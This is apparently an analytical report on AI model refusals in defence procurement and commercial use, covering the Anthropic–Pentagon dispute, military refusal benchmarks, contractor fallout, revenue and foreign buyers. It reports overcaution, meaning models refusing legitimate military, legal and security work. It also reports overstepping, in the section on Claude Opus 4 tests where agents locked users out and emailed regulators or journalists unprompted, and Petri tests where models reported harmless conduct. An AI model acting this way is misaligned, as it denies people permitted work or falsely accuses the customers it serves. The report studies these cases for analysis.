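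"Promptly" may overstate how quickly Anthropic fixed the problem. In emails between Amodei and Michael that began on 4 December 2025, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the issue was "now almost resolved", so the repair was still unfinished that month or later. But the court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem, or that it thought the company had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly.

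This is a guess, but the prompts may well have concerned dangerous pathogens, which the agency studies and which developers train their models to treat cautiously. If so, the model was reacting to a dangerous subject, not to an illegitimate use of power. It could not distinguish a government epidemiologist from someone planning an attack, and the remedy was to adapt the service for a customer whose purpose Anthropic could check.

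The incident shows that a supplier can correct mistaken refusals when a customer reports them, but that the customer may have to wait. Waiting is easier for an agency drafting reports than for one responding to an outbreak. The government's lawyers cited the incident repeatedly, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit treated refusals of government work as a point against Anthropic.

### What Anthropic has said about Claude Gov

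Anthropic advertises in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It says it built them from government customers' feedback and gave them the same safety testing as its other models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public sector business, calling them "custom-built".

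When a member of the public pastes a document marked top secret into a chatbot, there is some reason to suspect a leak. But intelligence analysts read such documents routinely, and a model that refuses because of the markings is of little use to them. Anthropic evidently regarded these refusals as a defect and reduced them.

But Anthropic is describing a product it sells, and it gives no refusal rate for either version. Its claim that the model refuses less is also limited to classified material. The claim doesn't show whether a model that stopped refusing material because of secrecy markings would still refuse to compile files on the president's opponents, or whether the same training removed both kinds of refusal.

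The Pentagon tested each new model before putting it into service, and Anthropic's role was to respond to feedback and requests, so officials could report any mistaken refusals that remained. Anthropic has said that government customers only ever praised Claude's performance, which suggests that the remaining refusals were tolerable, though this is again the seller's account.

### Tests with military questions

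The highest refusal rates come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a paper from EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the armed forces. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask. The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to consider unsafe. The company put the questions to 31 general-purpose models and three military ones.

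The general-purpose models' refusal rates ranged from 25.8% of the questions (DeepSeek R1) to 98.2% (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 each refused 45.1% and dodged another 12.8% by changing the subject or answering only in generalities.

Claude and Grok refused equally often, even though xAI accepted "all lawful use" with no known exceptions and Anthropic lost its contract over two exceptions. OpenAI also signed, and its public model refused about twice as often as either. The Pentagon may use different versions, but the results suggest that a supplier's contract terms are a poor guide to how often its models refuse.

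EdgeRunner argues that military models should never refuse, and it benefits commercially if ordinary models look unusable. But it also reported that one of its own products, EdgeRunner 20B, refused 96.7% of the questions despite being trained for military work. The OpenAI model it was built on refused 97.0%, so the training in military subjects had barely changed the refusal rate.

Some failures were easier to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a blank answer to 12.8% of the questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters around the model that a supplier could remove for a military customer. Refusal rates also depended on settings. One version of Grok 4.1 refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first, so a buyer who tests a model in one configuration learns little about how it will behave in another.

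Whether these refusals were mistakes depends on which customers the developer intended the model for. A question about terrorist tactics is routine for a soldier guarding a base, but a public chatbot cannot tell the soldier from a terrorist, so OpenAI may have wanted its public model to refuse such questions. If it supplied the army with a model that still refused 95% of them, most of those refusals would be mistakes.

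*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action instead of providing information. The team, from three Chinese universities, two of them in Hong Kong, built 136 scenarios from wars fought since 1945 and removed the names. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 8.1% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10.3% and GPT-5.4 Pro in 18.4%. Refusing was seldom the best response, because a model could do well by recommending a lawful plan.

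All three of these models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but none of the nine refused any set in the former Soviet Union, even though those were just as violent. An officer planning for the Middle East could therefore find a model almost useless even if it refuses only one scenario in twelve overall. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to filters for politically sensitive topics, which seems likely.

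They also scored how often each model's recommendations respected the laws of war, and concluded that refusals were "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. That is fair for the three leading models. Of these, Claude refused least and had the best compliance score, 92.0%, while GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often and scored 88.5%. But across all nine models, those that refused more usually complied better too, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 on the published figures. This is probably because the large models are better at recognising both legal limits and sensitive subjects. The smallest models refused at most 1.5% of the scenarios, and their recommendations were lawful less than 40% of the time.

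The compliance scores warrant some caution because three of the tested models, including Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro, also served as judges, though they had to follow checklists written by experts in military law.

*ARMOR 2025*, a Virginia Tech test by Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), found few refusals when it gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question concerns an attack on a valuable target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

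GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none of the questions. Johns and colleagues had checked the questions by hand to avoid violent content, so that keywords would not trigger a model's filters, and this probably explains much of the difference from EdgeRunner's results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model still refused questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1, which had refused least in EdgeRunner's test, refused questions in nine of the twelve categories.

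The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as whom a unit may attack and how it must treat detainees. But wrong answers were a bigger problem. Even the best models got about 5% of the questions wrong, while refusing hardly any.

| Test | What the models had to do | How the researchers chose the material | Share refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answer 221 soldiers' questions | Likely to trigger a refusal | 26% to 98% |
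| Li and colleagues | Plan for 136 battle scenarios | Based on real wars | 0.7% to 18% |
| Johns and colleagues | Answer 519 multiple-choice questions | Checked to avoid violent content | Near zero for leading models |

The earlier break-even formula needs the share of *all* requests that a model mistakenly refuses, which none of these figures measure. If one request in a hundred resembled the veterans' questions, and the model refused 45% of those and nothing else, it would mistakenly refuse 0.45% of all requests. In the earlier invented example, an agency could accept that rate if the model was worth $4 more per task than its obedient rival, but not if it was worth only $1 more. A headquarters where most requests resembled the veterans' questions could not use the model at all.

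### Requests that break the laws of war

The tests of military questions mostly measure how often models refuse legitimate work. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), of the non-profit Luxembourg Tech School, measured how often models comply with requests they should refuse. They wrote 322 prompts that violate 161 customary rules of war compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One asks which tactics are best for "terrorising the local population into submission".

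Mavi and colleagues tested eight models from late 2024 and early 2025, all long since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 prompts and GPT-4o refused 98.8%. Mistral Large had the lowest rate, 88.8%, and helped with 36 prompts. The prompts were about as blatant as possible, and a model that refused every request of any kind would also have scored 100%. The researchers found more weaknesses when they used technical language or asked for computer code. An official planning a real abuse would be more likely to write prompts like that than to say openly that they wanted to commit a war crime.

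The models also differed in how often they explained their refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99% of the prompts but gave an explanation in fewer than 8% of cases, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 80% of the time. Adding a standing instruction about the laws of war raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanation rate from 25% to 98% without any retraining, so a government buyer could make this improvement easily. If nearly all refusals are mistaken, staff need explanations to identify the few that are warranted.

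### Judging whether an authority is legitimate

A model that refuses to help with an abuse of power has to judge whether the person giving the order is entitled to give it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested a similar judgment with 1,290 invented cases in which a user asks for help breaking a rule made by someone with power over them, such as a government, a military commander, an employer or a landlord. In most cases the rule does not deserve obedience, because its maker had no right to impose it, it is unjust or absurd, or the user has an excellent reason to break it. In one case, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censors. The remaining cases involve fair rules, for comparison.

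Pattison and colleagues tested 18 model versions from seven families and found that the models refused to help users break a rule, or avoided the question, in 75.4% of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience. The models still refused 59.6% of those requests that did not need dangerous knowledge. They helped users break fair rules in only 4.2% of cases.

No model both helped often with requests to break indefensible rules and consistently refused to help break fair ones. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to break indefensible rules, but also with 33.5% of those to break fair ones. It was more permissive in general, not better at telling them apart. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests to break indefensible rules, and letting them reason first made no difference. Claude and Gemini did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate.

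A developer might reasonably argue that some of these refusals were correct, since it may not want its model to help people break rules at all. The study also covers people subject to authority rather than officials exercising it, so it doesn't show how often models refuse illegitimate orders. But it suggests that models are poor at the judgment needed to refuse such orders. In more than half of their refusals, the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience and still declined to help. A model asked to compile files on three hundred campaigners might likewise notice that the purpose is suspicious but compile them anyway, because it was trained to help with research requests.

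Telling a model who is asking does not reliably reduce refusals. *OR-Bench*, a collection of prompts by Cui and colleagues, includes many harmless requests that look harmful. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) added a claim of official authority to such requests and tested them on four small open-weight models, of a kind that a prosecutor's office might run on its own computers. The models could not check the claim, and they refused more often when it was included. The effect was much weaker in German than in French.

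The models' suspicion has some basis, because anyone can type that they are a prosecutor, but it penalises honest officials for explaining themselves. An agency could instead have its own system confirm a user's identity and role, provided the developer trained the model to trust that confirmation. This would help a clearance officer whom the model mistakes for a snoop, but it would not help the model judge requests from the president's staff, whose credentials would be genuine.

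### What a supplier can promise about refusals

A buyer that holds a model's weights can make the model refuse much less often, as FitzGerald and colleagues confirmed with one of their company's own models. A supplier that hands over the weights can therefore promise only how the model behaves on delivery. The contract could forbid the buyer to alter the model, but that would be another usage policy, and the supplier could not reliably check whether the buyer complied on a classified network.

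A supplier that keeps control of the weights can promise more. For example, OpenAI's models stay in the cloud, so the Pentagon would find it harder to train the refusals out of them unnoticed.

Published refusal rates cover only the models researchers had access to by early 2026, under the settings they used. Someone would have to test the copy in service to find out how often the military's version refuses legitimate work, or whether it would refuse to compile the president's files. The three hundred campaigners cannot run that test, though the department can at any time.

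## How companies and contractors responded

Anthropic sells Claude mainly to businesses, which had to decide whether to keep using it after the orders of 27 February. Most were reacting to the government's actions against Anthropic, not to Claude's refusals, so their decisions are better evidence of the drawbacks of depending on a supplier the government has punished than of whether companies mind a model that refuses.

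### Contractors who had to find Claude before removing it

Defence contractors had the least choice. In April 2026, TechNet and three other technology trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" to the D.C. Circuit (*Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*). Many of the associations' members sell to the government, and many use Claude to build what they sell.

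Removing Claude is harder than cancelling a subscription. Programmers use it to write code that ends up throughout a company's products, and often nobody can tell which lines it wrote. Other companies use it to check their products against the security standards the government requires. Even contractors that had never sold Claude to the Pentagon therefore had to ask whether it was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract".

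The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set the timetable in early March. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, and contractors had 180 days from the order to certify in writing that they had complied. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only to an office that showed it had no workable alternative. The associations said officials were in practice demanding action within days or weeks. They said some members needed at least six months to replace Claude without losing security, and many had found no good substitute for some of the work.

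The associations were arguing in support of Anthropic, named no companies and gave no sums, so it is hard to know how typical these cases were. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that, before its injunction of 26 March, defence contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and that many were looking to end it.

Contractors also had trouble learning the rules. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary published by the law firm Wiley Rein. They said that a contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, though the department might decide against that.

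Those assurances concerned the older statute, but the designation that survived was made under the 2018 Act. TechNet reads that Act's regulations as covering anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, which would seem to include a programmer's coding assistant. If so, Anthropic's victory in California removed the designation that would have been less of a burden on contractors.

One Anthropic partner outside defence, whose contract with the company was worth several million dollars a year, also left, switching to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The switch may well be connected to the agency's decision to move its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. Neither designation covered the agency, but the president's order did, and contractors usually stop using a product when their client has to.

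Lawyers advised caution even after courts ruled in Anthropic's favor. After the March injunction, Taft recommended "measured caution" in *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*, partly because more appeals were likely. A week after the August judgment, Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) pointed readers of *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* to the designation that the judgment had left in place. After the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

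This last suggestion goes further than the law requires, since contractors may still use Claude in their other work. But a company that keeps Claude for its commercial products but not its Pentagon contracts has to run two sets of tools and prove they never mix. If a rival model is nearly as good, dropping Claude everywhere may be cheaper. A supplier can therefore lose customers whom the designation does not legally cover, including some who don't object to the supplier's limits.

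The associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. An article on Blank Rome's website predicted in the spring that contractors would instead have to "fall in line with the government's demands or face the consequences". So far the second forecast looks more accurate, at least for AI developers. Google signed its classified agreement five days after the associations filed their brief, and several more suppliers followed.

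### Companies afraid of the government

More than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures. According to Anthropic's evidence, they expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the company and what might happen to them for associating with it. Investors raised similar concerns.

Amodei had told customers on 5 March that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. But in his post Hegseth had threatened every contractor, supplier and partner of the military, and a company could not easily tell whether it was one. In late April, almost a month after Lin had suspended the post, the trade associations were still asking whether a cloud platform that offers Claude alongside dozens of other models counted as a partner and, if so, whether it would have to stop offering Claude to customers with no government connection.

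These customers were afraid of being punished themselves. If they had mainly disliked Anthropic's restrictions, they could have complained much earlier, because the commercial version of Claude had always forbidden more uses than the Pentagon's version. Companies bought it anyway, which is modest evidence that businesses will accept limits in a contract, though mostly limits on things they had no plans to do, as when a bank agrees not to build autonomous weapons.

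Anthropic described its customers' alarm while asking a court for help, so it had reason to make the harm sound serious. It also told the court that if all the measures stayed in force, it expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. In that case, it expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

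### What happened to Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's revenue rose sharply instead. On 26 October the company made public its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter. The table's figures for the first two quarters are estimates calculated from these numbers.

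| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | What the government and courts did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | About $4.7 billion | Not given | Orders of 27 February, designations, injunction |
| April to June | About $11.6 billion | About 145% | D.C. Circuit leaves one designation in force; export controls on two models |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% | Controls lifted; one designation struck down, the other upheld |

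Investors, like customers, were not discouraged. Shortly before the designation, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Kalkine's *Anthropic under pressure*. By early June it had raised another $65 billion at about $965 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. That valuation put it ahead of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

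*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record a larger liability. The loss had nothing to do with lost customers, so it was not the disaster Anthropic had predicted. The business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

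None of this proves the forecast wrong. Anthropic had predicted what would happen if the full measures stood, and Lin suspended most of them after four weeks. The company may also have lost billions without the loss being visible in its revenue, which was about $33 billion for the first nine months and might have been $35 billion without the dispute. A shortage of computing power makes such losses even harder to detect, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill can sell a lost customer's capacity to another customer. Demand had outgrown Anthropic's supply, and it was renting a large data centre linked to Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival model Grok.

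### Why growth does not show that refusal sells

Anthropic's refusal probably isn't the main reason its sales rose, though some companies may have admired the stand and rewarded it. OpenAI, which signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was punished, also reported strong demand. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a "vertical wall of demand", although OpenAI had reportedly missed some of its internal targets.

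The slowdown in the third quarter fits the same explanation. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to the models: users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's data retention terms put some customers off Fable. Summer may also be a slow season. Anthropic's principles were the same in August as in May, and it won a famous court case over them that month, but its growth still fell by more than two thirds when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

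Buyers also can't get Claude's abilities without its trained refusals, so a company that picks Claude because it writes the best code may value the refusals, resent them or never have noticed them. To measure how much companies value refusals, someone would have to sell two versions of the same model at the same price, one with the refusals and one without, and see which version companies chose.

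The sales figures are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a developer loses the money it needs to stay competitive if it refuses a powerful buyer. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer and then raised $65 billion. This fits the earlier break-even formula if Claude was clearly better than its rivals. We can't tell from the figures what would happen if a developer with an average model refused a buyer, and such a developer would be much more tempted to give in.

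Anthropic told investors that government actions could still hurt its business. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, says the prospectus mentions possible "material revenue losses" from the February orders and the designation. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because the company could be sued for leaving one out, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that customers were leaving.

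One of the risks had already materialised in June, when the government imposed its export controls and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying. A company that had built its work around Fable would have minded this far more than an occasional refusal. It would also have learned that a supplier's relations with the government can interrupt its customers' business, whatever the government's reasons. The obvious protection for both companies and the Pentagon is a second supplier.

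### Consumers

Consumers reacted faster than companies, probably because switching chatbots takes a minute. On the weekend after the break, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled on 28 February from the day before, just after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal.

A one-day jump from a low base is weak evidence of lasting habits. By June, after the publicity had faded, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott wrote that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. People who switched were also expressing an opinion about surveillance and weapons, which is different from wanting a chatbot that might refuse their own requests. Opinion polls have the same weakness as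 evidence of demand, and answering one takes less commitment than installing an app.

### When the model reports its own customer

Anthropic did not aim its two bans at ordinary companies. In May 2025, it gave businesses a better idea of what a model might do to them when it published test results for Claude Opus 4 in a document called a system card. Testers had placed the model in invented organisations where it would find evidence of serious wrongdoing. They gave it tools such as email and a command line, and told it to act boldly or take the initiative.

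In these conditions Opus 4 often went beyond declining to help and locked users out of computer systems or sent the evidence to journalists and the police. In one test, while working for a drug company, it found what looked like falsified clinical trial data and emailed the Food and Drug Administration. Earlier models had done similar things, but less readily. Anthropic had not set out to train this behaviour, and it warned that an agent with incomplete or misleading information could report innocent people.

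Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had described the behaviour on X, and one of his posts spread without the conditions that produced the behaviour. Many readers were furious. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour did not occur in normal use. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behaviour a betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off. The loudest critics were software developers and founders on social media, who don't represent corporate buyers well, but a general counsel at a large company would probably have been at least as unhappy.

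Companies and contractors mostly objected to AI agents emailing regulators. It would be odd for a drug company to complain publicly that a model had declined to fake its data, and an honest board would be glad that it had. For the company, a refusal stops an employee from creating a liability, while a report to the regulator exposes one, or alleges one that doesn't exist if the agent is wrong. Franzen notes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the law has not settled when an agent's actions bind the organisation using it. If an agent writes to the regulator from a company account, the company's lawyers may therefore have to argue that the report was not the company's own.

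Mistakes would be the bigger problem in practice. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a year, and the model mistakes one in ten thousand for fraud. Refusing those tasks causes a hundred delays, but reporting them causes a hundred false accusations, any of which could start an investigation or ruin somebody's career.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others. In some of its tests, models tried to report companies for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The models seem to have responded more to suspicious details in the scenarios, such as secret documents and complicit managers, than to whether anyone would be hurt.

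In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic told Claude to rule out reporting its users to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. Anthropic said that Claude's judgment isn't good enough, that mistakes would be serious, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise a concern with the people it works for and decline to continue. This policy gave customers most of what critics of Opus 4 had asked for, while still allowing Claude to refuse.

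A model that refuses to help with wrongdoing but does not report it is safer for companies to buy and less useful to the public. If an executive is faking a clinical trial, the refusal reveals that the model has noticed, but only to the executive and not to the patients. The executive can then give the work to another model or finish it by hand. A human employee who refused the same order could later talk to a regulator, and the executive would have to worry about that.

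### Security firms and verified access

Among commercial uses, model refusals most obviously get in the way in cybersecurity. A firm hired to find weaknesses in a bank's network by breaking into it needs the same attack code as a thief. Security professionals have long complained that models refuse this work. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had created friction for people working in good faith.

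OpenAI announced a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber at the same time. Individuals can prove their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need a still more permissive model can apply for an invitation. OpenAI still bars everyone from some activities, including stealing data and testing systems without permission. Anthropic opened a similar Cyber Verification Program in April, alongside Claude Opus 4.7, whose new safeguards block risky cyber requests.

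Anthropic's Mythos model was too risky for general release because of its hacking skills. Under Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. At the time, the Pentagon was telling contractors to remove everything Anthropic made.

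These schemes resemble the fix Anthropic made for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Security firms wanted exemptions for themselves, but would not obviously benefit from lifting the restrictions for everyone, since criminals would then have the same tools. On dangerous subjects, commercial pressure has therefore pushed developers to vet customers as well as to make models more obedient.

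A security firm with verified access gives up some independence, because the developer can withdraw its approval in the middle of a job. That power is closer to the "operational veto" that Michael feared than anything in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Firms accept this dependence because the ordinary version refuses too much of their work. Large companies can pass the checks more easily than a lone researcher who finds flaws in their spare time.

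Verified access would not have helped with the falsified trial in Anthropic's test, because the manager's credentials would be genuine, as would those of the president's staff.

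## Governments outside the United States

When a government buys AI from an American company, either the company or the US government can stop the service. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit, and in June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreigner using its best models. No model refused a task in either case, but these cases help explain what foreign buyers now ask of their suppliers.

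### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Guardian revealed this on 6 August 2025 in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. Officers could replay and analyse conversations from Gaza and the West Bank. People in the unit summed up the programme as "a million calls an hour", according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.

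Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and said that its standard terms prohibit this type of use. On 25 September its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including evidence about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the defence ministry's subscriptions. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Israel Hayom (2025) still described it as a key supplier to the military.

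Microsoft did all this without looking at the recordings, because it had promised customers not to read their content. It searched its own accounts, emails and internal documents instead. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance, but it enforced the ban only after people with inside knowledge talked to journalists. Anthropic can't read military prompts either, so it would probably also depend on insiders happening to come forward.

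Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, before Microsoft acted, according to extracts from the Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ynet puts the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military would comment.

The unit lost Azure's analysis tools, and Israel Hayom expected a change of supplier to take time. But the unit kept the recordings, and could presumably resume analysing them once another company agreed to host them. It might even have been able to continue on Azure, because Microsoft disabled only some of the ministry's subscriptions. Microsoft does not read customers' content, so it would struggle to notice the same work under a different subscription.

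Microsoft's refusal delayed the customer more than stopped it, much as Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had done. A defence ministry in another country could conclude that it should keep sensitive data on its own computers and have a second supplier ready.

### France buys from Mistral

France began working with a domestic AI developer before either episode. In March 2025 its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first accord with Mistral AI, a French company that releases many of its models with open weights. The armed forces ministry said the aim was technological leadership and sovereignty. Army Recognition reported that a three-year framework agreement followed in December. It covers the armed forces and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Mistral's models run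 on France's own infrastructure, and the company tunes them on defence data (DefenseMirror, *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*).

The ministry announced the agreement on 8 January 2026, the day before Hegseth ordered that Pentagon contracts include "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still private, so it can't have been the reason for the agreement.

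Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the fear behind such purchases under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in May (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said that armies now rely on AI in their operations centres, and that a country that has to import it risks being denied it. He also thought it unthinkable to let Anthropic's Mythos scan the French army's code. Mensch has a commercial interest in stressing the danger because Mistral sells an alternative, but an example of it soon followed.

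On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A foreign government could reasonably wonder whether the model had been changed before access was restored.

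In *Dependance Day ?* (2026), the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, called the suspension the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warned about. It recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 to comply with a US executive order, and that American companies had cut off a French judge at the International Criminal Court from their digital services because US sanctions required it. The council warned that hosting American services in France would not prevent such cutoffs.

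The French government moved quickly that month, though it had probably prepared these steps earlier. On 17 June, it confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question from Albertini (2026) that the French firm ChapsVision would replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence service. Palantir is not known for refusing government work, so fear of refusals cannot explain that change. Two days later, the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. The announcement, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (Ministère des Armées, 2026), calls for control over the dependencies that France accepts. It mentions neither the United States nor models that refuse.

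These statements suggest that France fears the American government more than American suppliers, and that it worries little about models refusing requests. Mensch came closest to raising refusals when he told the inquiry that every model carries a certain politics, and that Europeans who import models import choices made in the United States or China. He also has a commercial motive, since he wants the money Europe spends on AI to pay for research in Europe.

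### What Mistral asks of the French army

Philippe Latombe, a member of the inquiry, asked Mensch what ethical limits Mistral had set itself, and mentioned Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mensch answered that Mistral, unlike some others, claims no say over how the armed forces ministry uses its products. He said the company explains how reliable the tools are and the army decides how to use them, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks.

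Thayer made the same argument for the Pentagon, but Mensch is a supplier describing his own company. Mensch also said that France needs AI in autonomous systems to deter an army like Russia's, which uses AI heavily in drones. He said that Mistral designs its systems to keep people involved in important decisions, but he presented this as good design rather than a condition of sale.

Mensch was describing company policy, and the contract may contain restrictions he did not mention. A model may also refuse some requests even if its supplier claims no say over how it is used. In Mavi and colleagues' test, Mistral Large refused most requests to break the laws of war. The French army may encounter fewer refusals, because Mistral tunes its models for defence work and the weights are on French machines, where the ministry could have them retrained.

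Buying AI from a French company protects France from a foreign government, but it does not protect French citizens if their own government misuses the system. Suppose the three hundred campaigners were French and opposed a French president, whose staff ordered the files from a Mistral model on the state's own computers. The US government could not cut off the service, and Mistral would not claim a right to object. The campaigners would have to rely on French law, the officials involved, and any tendency to refuse that remained in the model after tuning.

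### Britain wants freedom to modify

Britain still depends on American suppliers, so its Ministry of Defence has to decide how much control to leave them. Its main directive on the subject, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), tells officials to check whether foreign export controls would limit their freedom to "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". It also tells them to consider access to data, algorithms and the resulting models in contracts. A supplier that let nobody else alter its model would be a poor match for this guidance, whatever uses its policy allowed.

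The directive also fits poorly with Anthropic's kind of ban. It does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. Almost any use might be acceptable with enough human control. But the ministry also wants assurance that suppliers' technology is "consistent with shared ethical principles and values", which leaves some room for a model with its own values.

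The directive has no specific rule about refusals, but it asks officials to consider what a system should do in conditions it was not designed for, and whether it should "fail safe" (stop) or "fail operational" (keep working). A ministry that thought about refusals this way could accept them in its offices and reject them in its weapons, as the break-even calculation also suggested.

In March 2026 the British defence minister Luke Pollard answered a question in Parliament about whether AI companies under contract could be legally required to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance. He replied that the department "does not compel companies outside of contracts" (Pollard, 2026, *Armed Forces*). That is much milder than Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, but it leaves open what the contracts may require. Pollard also said that Britain rules out autonomous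 systems without appropriate human involvement and conducts only lawful and proportionate surveillance. Like the Pentagon's spokesman, he was offering the government's word, and a supplier worried about misuse would still have to decide whether that was enough.

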